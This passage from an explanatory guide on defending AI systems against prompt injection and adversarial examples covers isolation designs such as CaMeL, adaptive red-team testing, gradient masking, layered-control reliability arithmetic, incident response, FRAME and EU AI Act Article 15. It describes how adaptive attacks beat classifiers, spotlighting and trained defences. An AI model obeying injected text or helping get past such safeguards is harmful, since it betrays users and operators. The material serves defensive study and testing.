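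A screening classifier inspects each document before the model reads it. PromptGuard, one such classifier, discards anything it flags. Under one attack in the same study, it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the model it protected finished only 16.19 per cent of users' tasks because PromptGuard had removed documents it needed. If the insurer's filter deleted every suspicious letter, it would protect the model but also delete the garage's evidence about the cracked bumper.

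Classifiers also differ in how much protection they add. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browsing environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with an older set of safeguards and 1.4 per cent with an improved set. Classifiers that stopped every attack in earlier tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

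### Why the problem may never go away

David C argues that all three controls are attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". Operators should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit their effects. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

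His argument is not a proof, and he claims only that prompt injection may never be fully removed. Training might still produce a reliable enough separation, even though none is built in. The recent figures are the best evidence that it could. In Anthropic's coding test, 7.03 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. The Decoder reported the browsing results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also noted that OpenAI said in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

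It is too strong to call the problem solved. If Opus 5 and its safeguards failed in 2 per cent of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no failures about 7 per cent of the time. Even a low failure rate can let an attacker succeed through repeated attempts. If 0.2 per cent of injected letters worked, a gang that sent 1,000 would expect two false summaries. The insurer might accept that loss on small claims, but a bank whose model could transfer money probably would not. Repeated attempts do not help an attacker against a correctly written parameterised query.

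David C therefore puts more trust in safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and repeats a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot would have had no access to internal files while reading a stranger's email.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

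Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs based on a similar principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, the rest of the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents, which are free to choose any tool for any task, can offer reliable safety guarantees if built on current language models.

| Design | How it works | What an injection in outside text can still change | What the system can no longer do |
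|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Nothing, because the model does not read the text | React to results, or handle requests that are not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | The content of an action, such as the body of an email | Choose its next action from what it has just read |
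| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document | Tasks that need several documents read together |
| Two models | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text but has no tools | The text that the reading model produces | Plan from the wording of a document |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | The values that the program handles | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance |
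| Minimal context | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Anything in the retrieved results; the aim is to stop injections in the request | Use details of the request that the software has deleted |

In the two-model design, the planning model has to use information that it must not read. Suppose it has to send a reply to an address in a letter. It calls the reading model to find the address, and ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as "address 1". The planning model writes a command to send the reply to "address 1", and the software fills in the real address only when it carries out the command. An instruction hidden in the letter never enters the planning model's prompt, although it could still make the reading model return the wrong address.

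CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, reduces that remaining risk. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a system in which the model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the plan labels each piece of data with its origin and checks a policy before every use of a tool. A policy might allow the system to send a customer's file to the insurer's own staff but never to an address taken from a letter. A rule like this could have stopped EchoLeak, where confidential details went to an address supplied by an outsider. Microsoft's FIDES also controls where information may flow.

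The guarantee covers the choice of actions, and it holds only as far as the plan, policy and software are sound. Tools that look harmless can also do harm when used together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits itself to finding and moving files, and an injection could still use it to copy private documents to a public drive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

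Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the designs by reasoning through ten applications and report no success rates for attacks or tasks. What an application loses varies greatly. The researchers expect an email assistant to lose little by planning its actions first, because an incoming message should rarely decide what the assistant does next. A database assistant loses more, because it can no longer check whether its results answer the question.

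### Rebuilding the insurer's letter reader

The map-reduce design suits the insurer well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that finds invoices in a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly included, but could have achieved the same by sending an actual invoice.

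The insurer could likewise give each letter to a separate model with no tools. The model would fill in a short form rather than write a free summary: who sent the letter, the sum claimed, whether it mentions earlier damage, and whether it disputes the claim. Ordinary software would reject any value not on the permitted list or outside the permitted range. Under a fixed rule, the software could use an answer from a letter to send a claim to an assessor, but never to approve a payment or cancel another letter's referral.

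In the cracked bumper case, the customer's note could corrupt only its own form. The garage's letter would still produce "yes" for earlier damage, and the claim would go to an assessor. The customer could make the note look harmless, but writing a harmless note would have had the same effect.

The insurer could no longer use the summary as evidence for automatic payments. A solicitor's letter with 12 arguments does not fit a form, so a person would have to handle it. The assessor could still use a summary to find the relevant passages, but should have the original letters too, since the summary might contain whatever the attacker wanted the assessor to believe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so a confirmation button on every claim would be weak protection.

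The search for parts prices needs similar treatment. The insurer's software, not the model, should choose the supplier's website from an approved list, and it should put nothing from a letter into the web address it requests. A separate model can read the page and return a single number. An injection on the page could still change that number, so the software should compare it with earlier prices for the same part and refer large differences to staff.

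David C also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection. In the rebuilt system, the letter-reading model has no legitimate reason to request a tool or return a value outside the form, so the insurer should record each time it does either, along with the letter that caused it. Some of these will be ordinary mistakes by the model, but several from the same garage would justify having a person read that garage's letters.

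## Testing the boundary and estimating reliability under attack

The rebuilt letter reader should stop a hostile note from getting a claim paid. To find out whether it does, somebody has to write hostile notes, send them in with ordinary claims and see which payments go out. The insurer's other controls need the same treatment, in five steps:

1. State what the attacker knows, can do and may spend.
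2. Attack the whole path, from the file the insurer receives to the payment.
3. Let the attacker study every control and adapt to it.
4. Measure what the controls do to honest customers.
5. Repeat the test after each change.

### Running the test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the model's design and parameters, its training method and data, any randomness it uses, and the kind of answer it gives to queries. They think that in a convincing test the attacker should at least know the design and training method and be able to make queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

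An enforced limit on queries does constrain attackers, who can rent more computers but can't send 5,000 photographs a day through an account that accepts 20. The tester also has to specify how many accounts the attacker may have. The insurer might state that an attacker with two garage logins, full knowledge of the controls and no access to the parameters can get at most one staged claim in 100 paid within a month. A tester could disprove that statement, which is hardly possible with "our model is robust".

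The tester should submit real files through the app or the API and record whether the insurer pays. Passing an altered array directly to the damage model skips the decoder and the scaling step, so the tester may report attacks that no file could deliver and miss attacks that scaling makes possible. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) also advises including every component in the attack if possible, especially preprocessing. Evtimov and colleagues add that a system's designers should not be its only testers. Publishing the details would attract more scrutiny but would also give attackers the parameters, so a private audit may suit the insurer better.

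Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the defence should also adjust to the system's answers during the test. Their self-adjusting attacks got past Blacklight, which detects repeated queries, without relying on its rejections.

A photograph should count as safe only if it withstands every attack tried. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 photographs. Each attack alone leaves 70 photographs that withstand it, but if the three sets of 30 don't overlap, only ten photographs withstand all three attacks.

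The attack success rate means little without a measure of harm to ordinary users, because a filter that refuses every letter reduces that rate to zero. The insurer should also report how many honest claims it delayed, refused or sent to an assessor under the settings used in the attack test.

The system needs a new test after changes such as a new model version, an updated imaging library, a different threshold or a reworded prompt. Rerunning the old attacks shows only whether an old weakness has returned, so someone who knows what changed also has to look for new weaknesses.

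If *n* independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. The insurer would therefore need about 300 staged claims, all unsuccessful, to support its limit of one in 100. Even then, the result applies only to attackers about as capable as the testers.

### Blocked gradients that look like robustness

Seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference seemed robust because of gradient masking, which hides a model's weaknesses from gradient attacks. Using adaptive attacks, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits the original papers set.

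One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten positions, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Like rounding, this leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that made changes of up to eight brightness steps.

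Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved about 50 per cent. Adding the encoding had made the model weaker, because the developers had trained it against an attack that the encoding hindered.

The developers' own results contained a clue. Adversarial examples transferred from another model had reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, so an attacker without the parameters did better than one who had them. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs:

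- One large step works better than many small ones, although the longer search should do at least as well.
- An attack without the parameters beats an attack with them, although the second attacker could simply ignore the parameters.
- An attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random changes succeed where a gradient attack finds nothing.
- A much larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

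A defence can pass all five checks and still have a blocked gradient, but the checks take little effort to run. Mądry and colleagues had run them on their adversarially trained network, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some form of adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 that they examined. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr's team instead read each paper and its code, guessed why the defence might fail, and wrote the simplest attack that would test the guess. No single attack would have beaten all 13, so they concluded that nobody can fully automate this work. An operator who buys a scanning tool therefore still needs someone to analyse the particular system.

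### Old attacks and untested settings

Researchers testing language models have repeated the mistake in a simpler form, by using a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get harmful answers). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

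The team's automated attacks generated candidate texts, scored the results, kept the best and used them to write the next batch. On one set of tasks, a fixed list of injections had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting, the marking method that Microsoft uses, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The attack also beat three of four screening classifiers more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent.

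More than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a selected group of tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. NIST also recommends such competitions because real attackers keep tailoring their methods to particular targets.

These figures show that attackers could break the defences, but they are not estimates of how often a system will fail in use. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed attackers a lot of computing power. They also tested the defences on different tasks, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. The underlying models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones resist injection much better. The team still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

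Testers also often use the wrong settings. A test of the Pillow imaging library with a safe scaling method would have missed the vulnerability in an application that used the library's unsafe default. The opposite mistake is to measure an attack on a system without the limits a real operator would set, as may have happened with some of the attacks on object detectors. The insurer should copy the settings from every version of the system still in service, including old ones.

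### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose a large online shop uses a model to approve or refuse a million refund requests a day. It gets 1 per cent of ordinary requests wrong, which is about 10,000 failures. Attackers then add 100 hostile requests. Ten per cent of these pass the input boundary, and half of those deceive the model:

100 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 successful attacks.

The error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 1.0004 per cent. If ordinary errors are independent, their daily number has a standard deviation of about 100, so nobody would notice five more on a chart. A daily check of 1,000 randomly chosen requests would include one of the five about once every 200 days.

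Each of the five successful attacks also costs the shop more than an ordinary error, because the attackers chose it. If an ordinary error costs £2 on average, the 10,000 ordinary errors cost £20,000. If each successful attack costs £400, the five cost £2,000. The next day, the attackers can reuse whatever worked in all 100 of their requests. If all of them succeed, the shop loses £40,000, twice what it loses to ordinary errors, while the error rate is still only about 1.01 per cent.

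Accuracy on a random sample estimates how often the model fails on inputs like those in the sample. It doesn't measure how hard it would be for someone to find a failure, or what they would do with it. To estimate the risk from attack, the shop needs the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts. At 5 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 64 per cent. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent would help greatly, but 100 attempts a day would still produce about 36 successes a year, not counting any reuse of inputs that had already worked.

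### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

An operator might hope to lower the success rate by adding controls. If three controls each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, the share that passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

But if the same inputs pass all three controls, the share is 10 per cent, a hundred times as high. The correct calculation multiplies the share of inputs that pass the first control by the share of those that also pass the second, then by the share of inputs passing both that also pass the third.

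Even a small share of skilled attacks can make an estimate that assumes independent controls far too low. Suppose three controls each stop 90 per cent of attacks, and one attack in 20 is good enough to pass all three. Each control must then let through about 5.3 per cent of the other, cruder attacks. Hardly any crude attacks pass all three controls, but the skilled ones do, so about 5 per cent of all attacks succeed. That is 50 times the 0.1 per cent obtained by multiplying the three failure rates.

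Even 10 per cent is an upper limit only for the attacks tested. An attacker who adapts can raise every control's failure rate at once, as attackers did when they treated the detectors as one more label. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied two combinations of defences designed to complement one another and a third combination of three independent defences. Adaptive attackers beat all three combinations with small changes to the input. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that stacking several detectors for language models did not stop their attacks.

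Controls trained on similar data are likely to fail together, as are detectors that examine the same pixels. A stolen garage password also defeats several controls at once, because it gets the attacker past the login and gives them the garage's higher query limit.

To measure how well the controls work in combination, the tester has to run attacks through all of them together and count how many get through. The tester also has to count how many honest inputs the controls reject. If three controls each wrongly reject 1 per cent of honest inputs and their mistakes are independent, they reject nearly 3 per cent in total. Combining controls that miss different attacks may therefore increase false rejections, because those controls may also reject different honest inputs.

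### Operational profiles and an attacker who changes the mix

Engineers often estimate reliability from an operational profile, which is the expected mix of inputs. They divide the inputs into kinds, measure the failure rate for each, and weight it by how common that kind is:

overall failure rate = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs of kind *i* and *q*ᵢ is the failure rate for that kind. The insurer's profile might look like this:

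| Kind of photograph | Share of inputs | Mislabelled | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, common car | 80% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Dark or blurred | 15% | 14% | 2.1% |
| Unusual car | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All photographs | 100% | | 5.0% |

The profile helps when conditions change predictably. If dark photographs rise to 30 per cent in winter and clear ones fall to 65 per cent, the insurer can expect the overall failure rate to rise to about 6.7 per cent without retesting the model.

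A fraudster can raise the failure rate on their own claims from 5 to 14 per cent by sending only dark photographs. They can then look for the particular dark photographs that the model mislabels. The 14 per cent figure assumes that dark photographs arrive more or less at random, so reweighting the table would not predict the failure rate for copies of a photograph the model is known to mislabel, which may be close to 100 per cent.

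The insurer should publish both the failure rate for the ordinary profile and the success rate of a stated attacker with a stated budget. Adding a row for attacks wouldn't solve the problem, because the row's share and failure rate both depend on what attackers have learned. If managers want an annual figure for attacks, it should be a range, because it depends on the number of attempts. At a success rate of 1 per cent, ten attempts a year would produce an average of 0.1 successes, and 1,000 attempts would produce ten. Both figures would be too low if an attacker repeated a successful attack.

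### How quickly the operator notices and recovers

Once an attacker has a trick that works, the loss depends mainly on how long it keeps working. At 100 successful refunds a day, the shop loses £40,000 for each day it takes to react. Reliability therefore depends partly on monitoring and response, including when an attack makes outputs slow or missing. If an attack stops a service for six hours every 30 days, the service is available 99.2 per cent of the time; if staff can restore it within an hour, availability rises to 99.9 per cent.

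The shop can't rely on its error rate to reveal the attack, so it should watch for signs such as a run of large refunds to new accounts. It should also record timing to catch latency attacks that leave the answers correct. Gu and colleagues mention repetition and truncated outputs as further signs.

OWASP suggests logging each input with the preprocessing steps, the alarms it triggered, the model version and the output. When the shop discovers one fraudulent refund, it can search the logs for others that used the same trick. Language models may answer the same input differently each time, so a log of the answer alone would not be enough to reconstruct what happened. The logs should also show whether anyone has altered them.

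OWASP recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of alarm, based on how certain it is and how much harm is possible. One option is to switch to a more conservative mode, with fewer functions or extra filters. If the insurer discovered an attack that relied on dark photographs, it could stop paying those claims automatically and leave the rest of the service running. The stopped claims would go to assessors, who can handle only so many, so the fallback also needs testing under attack.

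Teams can also return to an earlier model version, but it may have weaknesses that the newer one fixed. Evtimov and colleagues found that a new check in front of the model is usually quicker to deploy than a replacement model. Teams should also add the attack from each incident to the test set, so they can check whether later changes reintroduce the weakness.

### What FRAME and the EU AI Act ask for

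Few operators can test every possible attack, so they have to choose. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present a largely automated way to rank them. Somebody who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about how it works, what one particular attacker could do, and how serious various failures would be. The software combines the answers with success rates from published research:

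risk = 10 × likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10.

FRAME calculates the likelihood of an attack by combining how feasible it is with how often similar attacks succeeded in the literature. It does this separately for digital and physical versions. If the two likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.2, the combined likelihood is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. With an impact of 0.8, the risk score is 4.8.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including a malware filter for email. People who worked on each system said whether they agreed with its five highest-ranked threats, and three specialists gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. Both groups had seen the rankings before judging them, and nobody attacked the systems. The result is evidence that informed people find the rankings sensible, but not that the scores predict successful attacks.

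Published success rates also don't reliably predict how well an attack will work on a particular product. The road-sign stickers, for example, worked far less often on real cars than on research models. FRAME can lower a score when the operator adds a defence, but it bases the reduction on published results too. For a system that ranks product reviews, adversarial training reduced the highest score for a deceptive review from 5.984 to 1.795, although nobody had retrained or attacked the actual model. The specialists suggested adding a question about the number of queries, which would matter a lot to the insurer. FRAME is best used to decide what to test first.

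Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use, to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. A company that only uses the system has other duties, including monitoring it and keeping logs.

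| | FRAME | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary method | Law for high-risk systems |
| Ordinary errors | Not its subject | The provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions |
| Attacks | A ranked list for a chosen attacker | Measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoning |
| Faults and recovery | Not its subject | Resilience to errors and faults, possibly through backup or fail-safe plans |
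| Evidence | Questionnaire answers and published success rates | No particular attack test or pass mark in the article itself |

A FRAME score would not show whether a system complies with the law. The five-step test would provide better evidence of compliance with Article 15, because it examines the provider's own system and can include detection and recovery. But the article sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

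Providers also have more time to comply, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so a model like PrivaLoan's would probably fall under the earlier date. For insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so the imaginary insurer's model for car damage claims would probably not be covered, and the insurer would have to set its own standard.
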